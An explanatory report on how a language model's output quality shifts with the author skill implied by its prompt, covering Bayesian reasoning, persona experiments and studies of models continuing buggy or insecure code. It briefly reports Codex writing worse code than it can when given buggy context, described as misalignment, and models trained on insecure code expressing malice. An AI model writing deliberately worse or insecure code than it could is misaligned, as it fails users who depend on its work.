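# How Language Model Output Quality Tracks the Competence Implied by the Prompt

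## What it means for a prompt to imply competence

A large language model writes by predicting, one piece at a time, what text comes next. The text it starts from, the prompt, contains a request and usually some evidence of its writer's skill, such as tidy or careless code, good or garbled spelling, or a claim to be an expert. The skill that a prompt suggests its writer has is its *prompt-implied competence*. The quality of the model's output can rise or fall with it. Researchers have measured this effect since at least 2021 in computer code, exam questions and chess, but they disagree about how large it is, what causes it, and whether anyone can use it to improve a model's work.

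Suppose a programmer wants a function that takes a list of deposits and withdrawals and reports whether a bank balance ever drops below zero. She pastes the same description at the end of two files and has the same model write the function in each. The first file contains short, working functions with clear names and accurate comments. In the second, a loop stops one item early, a rounding function mishandles negative numbers, and half the words in the comments are misspelled. Nothing in the second file affects the new function, so the bugs there don't make it harder to write. The two results may still differ, because the model predicts text, and in published code, careless code is usually followed by more careless code.

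Coding agents, programs that let a model read and edit a whole codebase, work with files like these all the time. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 68 percent of more than 15,000 professional developers used such agents at work every day. The paper also reports that newly written code can be drastically less secure when the existing code is insecure.

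### From predicted text to an assistant

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. After any run of tokens it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really did come next in an enormous body of human writing gets as high a probability as possible. To write more than one token, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

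$$p(t \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(t_k \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $t_1$ to $t_K$ are the tokens of the answer. Each factor is conditioned on the prompt and on the answer's earlier tokens. The model gets both the task and how the person wrote it from the same text, so a bug three functions earlier can in principle shift the odds of every token that follows. An early mistake in the answer also becomes part of the context for the rest.

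Picking the token is called *sampling*, and it is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks less probable tokens, so one prompt can produce answers of varying quality, and experimenters have to sample many of them to judge quality.

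A model with only this training is a *base model*, which continues documents. Given a question, it may well add more questions instead of answering, because some documents are lists of questions. The early remedy, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes, was to write a document where a good answer is likely to come next, such as a transcript of a person talking to a helpful assistant. One group put fourteen such conversations before each request. Developers now also train the model on dialogues of this kind, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind used in commercial chatbots.

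Marks and his co-authors at the AI company Anthropic think this later training mostly refines a character, the Assistant, that the base model could already portray, and leaves the underlying predictor in place. They are unsure how complete that picture is. If they are right, evidence about who is writing should still have some effect on what a chatbot writes. If the later training instead fixes the Assistant's skill at one level, the chatbot should write much the same function for both files.

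### What a model can do and what it does

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In this report, "competence" means the skill that a prompt suggests, so "capability" is the safer word for what they call competence.

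A model's performance on a test can easily fall short of its competence. Millière and Rathkopf cite a grammar experiment in which Hu and Frank asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked this question than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a base model that cannot reply in the format a test requires may still put its probability on the right completion.

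Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, make the distinction between capability and performance testable. They count a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to perform the task by rewording the prompt, training it a little more, or otherwise drawing on abilities it already has. Performance on a given prompt can therefore fall short of capability, which concerns the best prompt anyone could find. For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that omits how the testers prompted the model as a claim about one test configuration.

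Chen and colleagues also put numbers on the gap. Their model, Codex, came from OpenAI, which had trained it further on public code. They wrote 164 programming problems, the HumanEval set, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed the tests. The *pass rate* is the share of generated programs that do. If $n$ programs for one problem include $c$ that pass, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs drawn from them passes is

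$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

because the fraction is the chance that all $k$ draws come from the failures. At $k=1$ this is just $c/n$, the ordinary pass rate. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one program each and 70.2 percent with a hundred, from the same weights. How much of the larger figure deserves the name of capability is partly a matter of generosity. On one of the problems they print, a single program had a 0.5 percent chance of passing, and a hundred tries at those odds produce at least one success about 39 percent of the time.

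A pass rate can fall in two different ways. In a made-up example from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a model solves nine of ten tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth, for a pass rate of 90 percent. If the rate drops to 60 percent, the model may now solve six tasks every time and four never. Or it may still solve nine tasks, but each on only some of its four attempts. Passing six tasks three times and three tasks twice also gives 60 percent. A prompt that implies an unskilled author could cause either drop. The weights have not changed, so a better prompt might reverse both, but drawing more samples makes up for only the second.

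### How a prompt signals skill

A *demonstrated cue* is a sign of the writer's level of competence in the work itself, such as the loop that stops one item early or a run of correct functions. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted a single potential bug in half-written programs by changing an operator, and one model's pass rate fell by more than half. This drop isn't clear evidence that the model inferred anything about the writer, because the bug is inside the program it has to finish, and a model that continues faithfully from a wrong operator will fail either way. Bugs in neighbouring functions, as in the two files, are a cleaner cue.

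A *declared cue* only states the competence. Examples are "You are an expert in biology" and a famous programmer's name at the top of a file. The most common form is the *persona prompt*, which tells the model who to be or who is writing. Declared cues are popular because they are easy to write, but this may also make them weaker evidence, since many people who call themselves experts online are not.

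An *incidental cue* is one the writer never meant to give, such as a misspelling or untidy formatting. A drop in accuracy after such a cue may not mean that the model has inferred a less competent writer. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), rewriting test questions as casual speech reliably lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 pairings of model and benchmark, and raised it in one. Removing capitals and punctuation had almost no effect, even though it makes a prompt look careless. Where accuracy fell, the models had set up the wrong problem, which looks more like misreading the question than lowering their estimate of the writer.

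Typing errors raise the same doubt. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) uses four versions of each prompt: clean, rephrased as a second-language speaker might write it, misspelled, and both rephrased and misspelled, with three corruption rates from 0.1 to 0.7. This design can show whether the two effects add up. It cannot by itself separate the effect of appearing hasty from the effect of losing information, because heavy corruption does both.

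### Whose skill the prompt describes

A cue also has to describe someone. In a code file, that is normally the author, and a base model continues writing as the author. In a chat, it can be the assistant or the user. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using 162 roles and 2,410 factual questions, with prompts such as "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer". Describing the user worked slightly better on average.

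The same errors in a prompt can imply different levels of competence in the text that follows, depending on who writes that text. If a question full of misspellings appears in someone's private notes, the same person writes the next line, and a predictor should expect more misspellings. On a forum, the next line comes from whoever replies, often a person who knows more than the asker. Similarly, when a user pastes a buggy function into a chat, the bugs are the user's, and a good assistant would fix them. Chen and colleagues thought Codex was more like a system that continues the prompt in line with its training text, following confused code with more confused code even if it could do better.

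### Holding the task fixed

An experiment can separate these effects by holding the task fixed, changing only the cue, including a condition with no cue, and scoring every answer against tests or a known answer key. Chen and colleagues did this with code. For each of 30 HumanEval problems, they wrote a subtly wrong solution that runs but gives a wrong result. Codex then attempted the same 158 problems after three worked examples with correct solutions, after three with buggy solutions, and with no examples. No problem appeared among its own examples. Because every condition uses the same problems, differences in problem difficulty don't bias the comparison.

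Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. It also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones, so its default performance was not its best. This second gap is harder to interpret because correct examples suggest a skilled author but also show what a finished answer looks like. Buggy examples show the format just as well, so comparing them with correct examples gives better evidence about the effect of implied skill than comparing correct examples with none.

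Persona studies need the no-cue condition even more, and several have lacked it. Salewski and colleagues had a model answer MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, in the role of an expert in the question's own subject, of experts in neighbouring subjects, and of experts from unrelated fields. Accuracy was highest for the matching expert and lower for the unrelated ones. So the declared cue does move accuracy. Whether any expert beats the model left alone is another matter, because no question went in without a persona. The study did include neutral personas, but "average student" and "average person" are themselves declared cues, of middling skill. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, list it among the studies whose missing control makes the effect of personas hard to isolate. The quantity they want instead is

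$$M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$$

where $M$ is the score on task $T$, $p$ is the expert persona and $\varnothing$ is no persona at all.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) included a no-persona control in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6 percent with no persona, 68.0 percent with the briefest expert persona and 66.3 percent with the longest. If a novice persona had scored 60 percent, the briefest expert persona would have beaten it by eight points, but adding that expert persona to a prompt without one would still have lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

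Any change of wording might shift the score, and this explanation also has to be ruled out. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) uses paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as controls, so any spread among them reflects only sensitivity to phrasing. Luz de Araujo and colleagues went further and gave models names and favourite colours, which are irrelevant to any exam. Performance dropped by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Given swings that large, a gain of a few points from the word "expert" on a single task is weak evidence that implied competence improves output.

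If a well-controlled experiment does find a difference, the model may have a *latent skill variable*, an internal quantity that represents how skilled the author is. Correct code, the word "expert" and clean spelling may all affect it. Or the difference may come from separate habits that have similar effects, such as copying errors, matching the style of a textbook and handling garbled words poorly. Even if the variable exists, it is unclear how far a prompt can raise it. The Codex results show that bad examples can make a model's output worse. A good cue might only recover what the model already does on its better attempts, and it is much harder to establish whether one can raise the output to the level of the best authors in the training text, or past them.

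## Why predicting text rewards estimating the author's skill

The people who wrote the training text made mistakes, so a model that predicts their text well has to assign some probability to mistakes. How much depends on who is writing. In the bank-balance example, the probability should be lower for the tidy file than for the careless one. A model that can tell the two authors apart will predict both files better, so training favours this ability even without labels on the files.

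### The mixture formula

Let $s$ be the author's skill, $x$ the prompt and $y$ a possible continuation. An ideal predictor is one whose probabilities match the true frequencies in the kind of text it learned from. For such a predictor,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, s)$$

The factor $p(y \mid x, s)$ is the probability that an author of skill $s$ who wrote $x$ would write $y$ next. It depends on $x$ as well as $s$ because the prompt determines the task, and even an excellent programmer won't write a sorting function where the file needs a bank-balance check. The factor $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the author has skill $s$, given the prompt. The prediction is thus an average of what authors at each skill level would write, weighted by how likely each level is.

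Bayes' rule gives the weights:

$$p(s \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, p(s)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the share of authors in the training text with skill $s$, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the chance that such an author would write the prompt $x$. A cue shifts the weights only if authors with different skill levels produce it at different rates.

### What one bug is worth

Suppose 80 percent of authors are careful and put a bug in 5 percent of their functions, while the other 20 percent are careless and put a bug in 40 percent of theirs. Suppose also that nothing except the author's type links one function to the next. In an empty file, the chance that the first function is buggy is

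$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.12$$

Now suppose the file already holds one buggy function. Out of every 100 first functions, 12 are buggy, and careless authors wrote 8 of those 12. The chance that this author is careless has gone from 20 percent to two in three, and the chance of a bug in the next function is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.05 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.40 \approx 0.28$$

If the first function was clean, the author belongs to a group of 88, of whom 12 are careless, and the chance of a bug next falls only to about 10 percent. The same arithmetic covers longer files:

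| Functions already in the file | Chance the author is careless | Chance the next function is buggy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12% |
| One clean | 14% | 10% |
| Ten clean | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| One buggy | 67% | 28% |
| Two buggy | 94% | 38% |
| One buggy, then five clean | 17% | 11% |

One bug raises the expected bug rate by 16 points, while one clean function lowers it by about 2, and it takes five clean functions to undo a single buggy one. A bug moves the estimate more because bugs are rare in this population. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the updated estimates after the first function must average 12 percent. A bug, which appears 12 percent of the time, must therefore move the estimate about seven times as far as a clean function, which appears 88 percent of the time. Errors move the estimate more than correct work wherever most work is correct. On a problem so hard that most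 authors fail, a correct solution would move it more.

The expected bug rate in the table can't fall below 5 percent, the rate of the best authors in the population, however much clean code the file contains. This is because it is a weighted average of 5 percent and 40 percent. Adding better authors would lower this limit, but approaching it could take a lot of evidence. If one author in a thousand had a bug rate of 1 percent, a file would need about 160 clean functions before the predictor gave this rare expert the same probability as an ordinary careful author, because both write clean functions nearly all the time. Code that only an expert could write would raise the expert's probability much faster. The limit applies to text sampled in proportion to the predicted probabilities. Software that always picks the most likely token can avoid some of the rare mistakes.

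For each token, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model only had to predict whether each function was buggy or clean, always guessing a 12 percent chance of a bug would give an average loss of 0.53 bits per function. Also using one earlier function would lower the loss to 0.51 bits, a reduction of only about 4 percent, and knowing the author's type for certain would lower it to 0.42. But skill also shows in variable names, comments, error handling and choice of library, so the same estimate would improve predictions of many more tokens than the buggy ones.

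### Why a label may change little

A declared cue affects the calculation in the same way as a bug does, through its *likelihood ratio*, the probability that a careful author would write it divided by the probability that a careless one would. If 10 percent of each group puts "written by an expert" at the top of a file, the ratio is 1 and the expected bug rate stays at 12 percent. If careful authors are twice as likely to write it, the rate falls to about 9 percent, a slightly smaller improvement than two clean functions would bring. Placing the same label above a function with a bug in it lowers the rate only from 28 percent to 22.5. If careless authors are twice as likely to write the label, it raises the expected bug rate from 12 percent to about 17.

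The value of a label depends on where people use it. "Professor" in a journal byline has a high ratio because editors check it, while "expert" in a forum signature probably has a ratio close to 1. A famous programmer's name in a file header should have a higher ratio than either word, since that programmer wrote most of the files that carry it. This reasoning doesn't fully apply to a persona prompt given to an instruction-tuned model, where the user writes the label and the model writes the answer. The model may treat "You are an expert" as a request for a certain manner rather than as evidence of anyone's skill.

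*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an early experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans that used questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a generic prompt, about 38 percent of the model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully about them, raised this to 58 percent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 percent. Neither prompt contained any information about the test questions. But the professor prompt also included truthful answers to other questions and an explicit statement that the author wanted to be truthful, so the professor's title may have contributed very little of the 20-point gain.

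### Where the idea comes from

Andreas sees this experiment as one case of a more general claim. He argues that when a language model predicts the next word, it sometimes partly infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that this inference influences what the model writes.

Andreas's clearest demonstration is a toy encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article contains ten statements by one author and doesn't name the author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles. He then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a model's internal state, on the network's state partway through an article. It identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy.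 When he set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles, 89 percent of the statements it produced were A-type. The network had learned to distinguish author types because it needed to do so to predict the next statements. However, these authors differ in what they believe, not in how well they write. Andreas also built only three clearly defined types into the data, and he stresses that the evidence from real models covers only narrow parts of an author's state.

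Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give a mathematical account of how a model learns from examples in its prompt. A model that reads "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it on lists like that. They propose that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, which determines how one word leads to the next. The model has to infer the concept to predict the document, and it does the same with a list of examples. Their central equation is the mixture formula with "concept" in place of skill.

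Xie and colleagues then prove that the true concept comes to dominate as examples accumulate. For each rival concept, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the prompt's probability under the rival and its probability under the true concept, then average this over the examples. If the average converges to a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added, just as each clean function in the table multiplies the odds of a careless author by about 0.63. This happens only when each example carries enough information to outweigh the harm from the prompt's unnatural form. Real documents rarely jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian account of learning from examples and describes several later papers that relax their assumptions.

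Experiments on artificial data are consistent with the proof. Xie and colleagues trained small models on text generated from five concepts, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When all the training text came from one concept, leaving nothing to infer, extra examples didn't help. Prompts built on concepts absent from training also failed. If skill works the same way, a prompt can lead a model to write like one of the kinds of author in its training text, but can't easily make it write like a kind that was absent.

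This process can also be described as simulation. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) take up a proposal by the pseudonymous writer Janus that a language model is a simulator, able to produce many characters, none of which is the model itself. They suggest that at any point in a conversation, the model maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer never settles on an object. A chatbot asked to reveal the object will name one that fits every earlier answer, but if the user regenerates the reply, it may name a different one that also fits.

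Skill can behave like the object in that game. After one buggy function, an ideal predictor still allows for both a careless and a careful author. If you sample many continuations of the file, about two-thirds will read like a careless author's work and the rest like a careful author's. Each sample also becomes more consistently careless or careful as it goes on, because the model's own output becomes part of the context. A bug that the model wrote by chance raises the odds of another just as much as a bug that a person wrote.

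Marks and colleagues, who credit Andreas, Janus and Shanahan for the idea, extend it to training. They argue that training a model on a response makes its Assistant more like a character who would give that response. Training on insecure code in answer to ordinary requests can make a model express malice in unrelated conversations, but the effect goes away if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The request then explains the code, so the code is not evidence of the writer's character. Similarly, bugs in a prompt should be poor evidence of a careless author if the file is titled "find the errors", because a skilled teacher would have put them there on purpose.

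### Other reasons for worse output after bad context

A model that writes worse code after bad code may not be estimating anyone's skill. At least four other mechanisms could cause the same drop in quality, and each needs a different control.

The simplest alternative explanation is copying. Language models are very good at continuing patterns, such as loops that stop one item early. A copying model would repeat the kinds of error it has just seen, while a model that had lowered its estimate of the author would also make other kinds. An experimenter can therefore fill a file with off-by-one loops and ask for a function that has no loop, or surround the task with code that works but has clumsy names and misspelled comments. If the new function is still worse, copying can't be the whole explanation. The Codex experiment doesn't settle this, because the buggy examples that Chen and colleagues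 wrote included off-by-one errors and single-character slips, and a higher overall frequency of bugs could come from repeating those or from making new ones.

Sometimes the model has to build on the broken code, as in the half-written programs of Dinh and colleagues. The pass rate of one model, CodeGen, was 54.9 percent when the first lines were correct, 3.1 percent when one operator in them was wrong, and 9.3 percent with no partial solution, so the flawed start was worse than none. The Codex experiment avoids this problem because its bugs are in finished functions that the new function never uses.

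A model may also reproduce a particular bug that it memorized in training. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models real Java code up to a line where developers had once made a mistake and later fixed it. On average, 44 percent of the bugs that the models produced were identical to the historical one, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o the figure was 83 percent. The buggy versions are public, so the models may well have seen them in training. But an identical bug doesn't prove memorization, because a person and a model can make some natural mistakes independently. In one case, the second of two iterators should have come from the second object, but both the original developer and GPT-3.5 took it from the first. The Codex experiment ruled out memorized bugs by using newly written code whose bugs had never been published.

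Finally, the model may perform badly simply because the context is so unlike its training text. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, since public code contains plenty of poor work and they chose bugs of a common sort. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it. In some of Xie and colleagues' artificial settings, a few correct examples made accuracy worse than no examples did, and they suspect that the unusual layout of the prompt was distracting. Those data had no careless authors, so unfamiliar text may do harm even without signs of low skill. A good test would compare common bad code, rare bad code, common good code and rare good code. Both rare kinds should make the model's output worse if unfamiliarity is the cause. If the model is estimating skill, both bad kinds should make it worse, and rare but excellent code should improve it.

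### What the formula leaves open

The mixture formula holds for any predictor that matches its training text, whatever happens inside it. It also holds for any way of sorting authors, even by birth month, though hardly any prompt would change the weights in that case. So when a model's bug rate rises after a buggy function, as the formula requires, that doesn't show that the network computes $s$. A learned association between earlier and later bugs in a file would produce the same rise. Shanahan and colleagues decline to claim that a model represents its characters internally. Andreas claims that models do represent some properties of authors, and the toy encyclopedia supports him for the properties he built into it.

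Real networks also seem to only approximate the ideal calculation. In the worked example, the order of the functions doesn't affect the estimate. But when Xie and colleagues tested a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, its accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percent from one order to another. They had designed the data to suit this kind of inference, whereas commercial models learn from far messier text.

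Even a perfect estimate of the author's skill would not guarantee skilled work, because the network also has to be able to write what such an author would write. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Marks and colleagues think that when a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, the cause is usually a limit of the model itself, like the author's ignorance in the second case. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell which cause applies, but a change in the answers when only the cue changes is better evidence that the model is adjusting to the implied author. To find out whether an internal estimate of skill causes that change, researchers need a setting where they can measure skill precisely, such as chess, and a way to look inside the network.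 They may find one variable for skill, or many *registers*, learned styles tied to particular kinds of source, that happen to differ in quality.

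## How models continue buggy and insecure code

Code is convenient for studying implied competence because tests can show whether a program works and simulated attacks can show whether it is safe. Researchers have repeatedly found that models write worse code when the prompt contains bad code. The cause is harder to establish, because a lower estimate of the author's competence, copying from the prompt, and memorized bugs can all produce the same result. Most experiments that try to separate these causes date from 2021 to 2023 and used models that are long obsolete. Their pass rates are outdated, but their designs still provide some of the best evidence about the mechanism.

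### Buggy examples and larger models

The wrong solutions that Chen and colleagues wrote for their 2021 Codex experiment contain bugs that are easy to overlook. One solution is supposed to list the planets that orbit between two others, but it works only if the planet nearer the sun comes first. Given Earth and then Mercury, it lists no planets, although the description above the code gives Venus as the answer. A careful programmer would probably have caught this, so the bug is evidence that the code's author was not careful.

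Some of the prompts also included a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". The comment helped a little, but Codex still did worse than after correct examples. This isn't surprising, because Codex was trained to continue files rather than to follow instructions in comments, and the programmer who wrote this comment apparently knew about the bugs and left them in.

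The gap in pass rates between prompts with and without bugs grew with the size of the model. Larger Codex models solved more problems overall. With one attempt per problem, a version with 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) solved 13.2 percent of HumanEval, and the 12-billion-parameter version solved 28.8 percent. Pass rates also rose with size after buggy examples, but more slowly. A wider gap in percentage points does not necessarily mean a larger proportional loss. If a small model's pass rate falls from 10 percent to 8 and a large model's falls from 30 to 24, the gap triples, but both models lose a fifth of their successes. Chen and colleagues published the trend as curves and claimed only that the gap grew, not that the proportional loss did.

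Chen and colleagues called this behaviour misalignment. They define a model as misaligned if it writes bad code when the user wants good code, even though it could write good code and could tell which the user wants. Codex could write better code, as its results after correct examples show. It is less clear whether it could tell what the user wanted. They assumed that a little extra training would teach it to recognize the instruction in the comment, but they didn't try this.

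The size trend gives some support to Chen and colleagues' view that Codex wasn't simply confused by unfamiliar input, since an odd prompt should confuse a larger model less easily. The trend doesn't rule out copying, which remains the most serious alternative explanation.

### One function, seventeen prompts

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad et al., 2021) tested a much wider range of cues on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that ran on a descendant of Codex. Copilot had to write a Python function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database and returns the number of subscriptions removed. The function is vulnerable to SQL injection if it pastes the address straight into a database command, because an attacker can then enter a command in place of the address.

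Pearce and colleagues requested 25 suggestions for each of 17 versions of the prompt and discarded those that wouldn't run. They then counted the vulnerable ones with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses. They didn't check whether the functions did their job. Fisher's exact test, applied to their counts, gives the probability of a difference from the control at least this large if the change had no effect:

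| Change to the prompt | Kind of cue | Vulnerable suggestions | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 6 of 25 | – |
| Well-known developer as author | Declared | 4 of 25 | 0.73 |
| Lead author of the paper as author | Declared | 11 of 24 | 0.14 |
| Note: "fixed sql injection vulnerability" | Declared | 12 of 25 | 0.14 |
| Comment asking for "a secure manner" | Instruction | 10 of 25 | 0.36 |
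| Misspelled words | Incidental | 13 of 23 | 0.04 |
| Tabs instead of spaces | Incidental | 9 of 25 | 0.54 |
| Database password kept out of the file | Demonstrated | 8 of 25 | 0.75 |
| Safe database function added | Demonstrated | 0 of 18 | 0.03 |
| Unsafe database function added | Demonstrated | 17 of 18 | 0.000005 |

The other seven changes, such as rewording the comment or switching database libraries, each led to between 6 and 13 vulnerable suggestions.

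With 16 comparisons against one control, chance alone should produce about one result with a probability below 0.05. A strict correction lowers the threshold to about 0.003, which only the unsafe function meets. The safe function falls short mostly because the control had only six vulnerable suggestions. But 0 of 18 suggestions were vulnerable with the safe function and 17 of 18 with the unsafe one, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that misspellings matter is weak at best. All these probabilities assume that the suggestions are independent, but 25 answers to a single request may not be.

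The declared cues had no clear effect. The well-known developer was Andrey Petrov, lead author of a very popular Python library, and Pearce and colleagues expected his name to help because so many people had vetted his code. It may have helped, but it was followed by only two fewer vulnerable suggestions than the control's six. The experiment was too small to detect a moderate benefit, since even one vulnerable suggestion out of 25 would not have differed significantly from the control. Hammond Pearce's own name, the note about a fixed vulnerability and the request for security were all followed by more vulnerable code than the control, but chance could explain these differences too.

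The control prompt may have produced fewer vulnerable suggestions by chance. The 14 other prompts, excluding the two that added a database function, averaged 37 percent vulnerable suggestions, compared with the control's 24 percent. Against that average, Petrov's name looks more helpful and the misspellings less harmful, but neither difference would be statistically significant after the correction. These differences amount to only a few suggestions, so the experiment doesn't prove that a famous name improves code or that spelling mistakes make it worse.

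In a separate test, Copilot had done better when the existing code followed the good practice of loading database passwords from outside the file. Pearce and colleagues guessed that good practices tend to appear together in public code. A model would infer a competent author by the same reasoning. But when they made the same change in the SQL task, vulnerable suggestions rose from 6 to 8 out of 25. If Copilot had raised its estimate of the author's general skill, it should have written safer queries too. A modest improvement could have gone unnoticed in so small a sample, but the output clearly changed when the file contained an example of what Copilot was about to write.

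### Copying from nearby code

*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) tested more directly for copying, using Codex and CodeGen, an openly available code model. In some prompts, an unrelated function came before a HumanEval task. The function had a sensible description, but its body was a single useless line, such as one that did nothing or printed "Hello world!". Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9 percent to between 2.4 and 10.6 percent, depending on the line, and it reproduced the line in 62 to 93 percent of its answers.

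Programmers use statements that do nothing, such as Python's `pass`, as placeholders in functions they plan to write later. A model might reasonably predict from these placeholders that the next function is also unfinished. A prompt can therefore make a model's output useless without suggesting that its author is unskilled.

In their other experiment, Jones and Steinhardt showed Codex a flawed version of the function it had to write. They named the experiment after *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they hear. The flawed version began with the opening lines of a correct solution, then looped through the function's inputs and printed each one. The prompt then repeated the task with the correct opening lines already in place. When the prompt included at least one of these lines, Codex reused the start of the printing loop in 32 to 61 percent of its solutions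 and the printing command in 26 to 44 percent. Codex usually didn't copy the whole function, and renaming the flawed version made almost no difference.

In 3 to 11 percent of all answers, Codex used the copied loop in a correct solution. This looks more like copying than like Codex inferring a less skilled author, because Codex reused particular lines. Copying and skill inference could still happen together. But copying is the simpler explanation for the Copilot result, where the added database function already contained either a safe or an unsafe way to build a query.

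### A bug inside the unfinished program

Dinh and colleagues gave their models half-written programs that already contained a bug, drawn from two datasets. Buggy-HumanEval contains 1,896 programs from 107 problems, and each program has one reversed operator, such as a minus in place of a plus. For buggy-FixEval, they used pairs of programming contest entries in which the same person had submitted a wrong program and then a correct one. They kept 292 pairs and gave the model the first half of each program.

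They tested two sizes each of CodeGen and InCoder. On buggy-HumanEval, the four models completed 41.1 to 54.9 percent of the programs correctly when the first part was right, and 0.5 to 3.1 percent when it contained the reversed operator. On the contest programs, the ranges were 24.1 to 37.8 percent and 1.2 to 4.3 percent. A larger, 16-billion-parameter CodeGen fell from 68.9 to 4.4 percent on buggy-HumanEval. As CodeGen's size increased, the gap grew from 42 points to 65, but the share of successes lost to the bug shrank slightly, from 98 percent to 94. The Codex curves leave open whether that share grows along with the gap.

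The collapse is not strong evidence that models respond to bad code, because in most cases they failed by not responding to it. In the bank-balance function, one of the HumanEval problems, a correct solution adds up the transactions and returns "True" if the balance is below zero. Dinh and colleagues reversed the comparison so that the code checks whether the balance is zero or more. The usual next line, which returns "True", now reports an overdraft for an account that isn't overdrawn. The model could still complete the program correctly by skipping to the next transaction when the balance is fine and returning "True" otherwise, but it would have to abandon the usual ending.

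Dinh and colleagues found that CodeGen's most common completion was the same after the correct and the buggy beginnings in 90 percent of cases. They also took the completions that the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen had written after buggy beginnings and attached them to the correct ones. These passed 40.8 percent of the time, compared with 54.9 percent for completions written after the correct beginnings. So of the 52 points that the model lost to the bug, about 38 came from the bug still being in the program and only 14 from changes in what the model wrote. Even those 14 points may not reflect worse code, since a completion that compensates for a reversed operator will fail once the operator is corrected.

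This is evidence against the idea that the model inferred a careless author and wrote code to match. A single reversed operator may be weak evidence about an author, and a model's probabilities can shift without changing its most likely completion. Still, a large drop in implied skill should have made the transplanted completions much worse than they were.

On the contest programs, by contrast, transplanted completions passed only 4.6 percent of the time, barely more than the 4.3 percent after the faulty half. These completions clearly did depend on the bad code. They may have been lower in quality, or they may have followed the mistaken plan in the first half so closely that they no longer fitted the correct one. Dinh and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is right.

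One repair method locates the bug by finding the line with the token that a language model rated least likely relative to its top choice. This identified the right line about 82 percent of the time on buggy-HumanEval and 53 percent on the contest programs. A language model's predictions therefore usually contain evidence of the bug, but a model asked only for the next line doesn't use it. Rewriting the suspicious line before completing the program raised the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen's pass rate on buggy-HumanEval from 3.1 to 24.9 percent. The same procedure lowered its pass rate on correct beginnings from 54.9 to 49.6 percent, because it sometimes changed code that was already correct.

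### Bugs that models may remember

A model can also produce a bug when nothing in the prompt looks careless. Guo and colleagues had models write lines of code that Java developers had once got wrong. They took the bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects with their fixes, and kept the 546 that a developer had repaired by changing existing lines. One line can't run by itself, so they classified each model's line by its textual similarity to the buggy and fixed versions. On average, the models came closer to the fix 151 times and to the bug 149 times.

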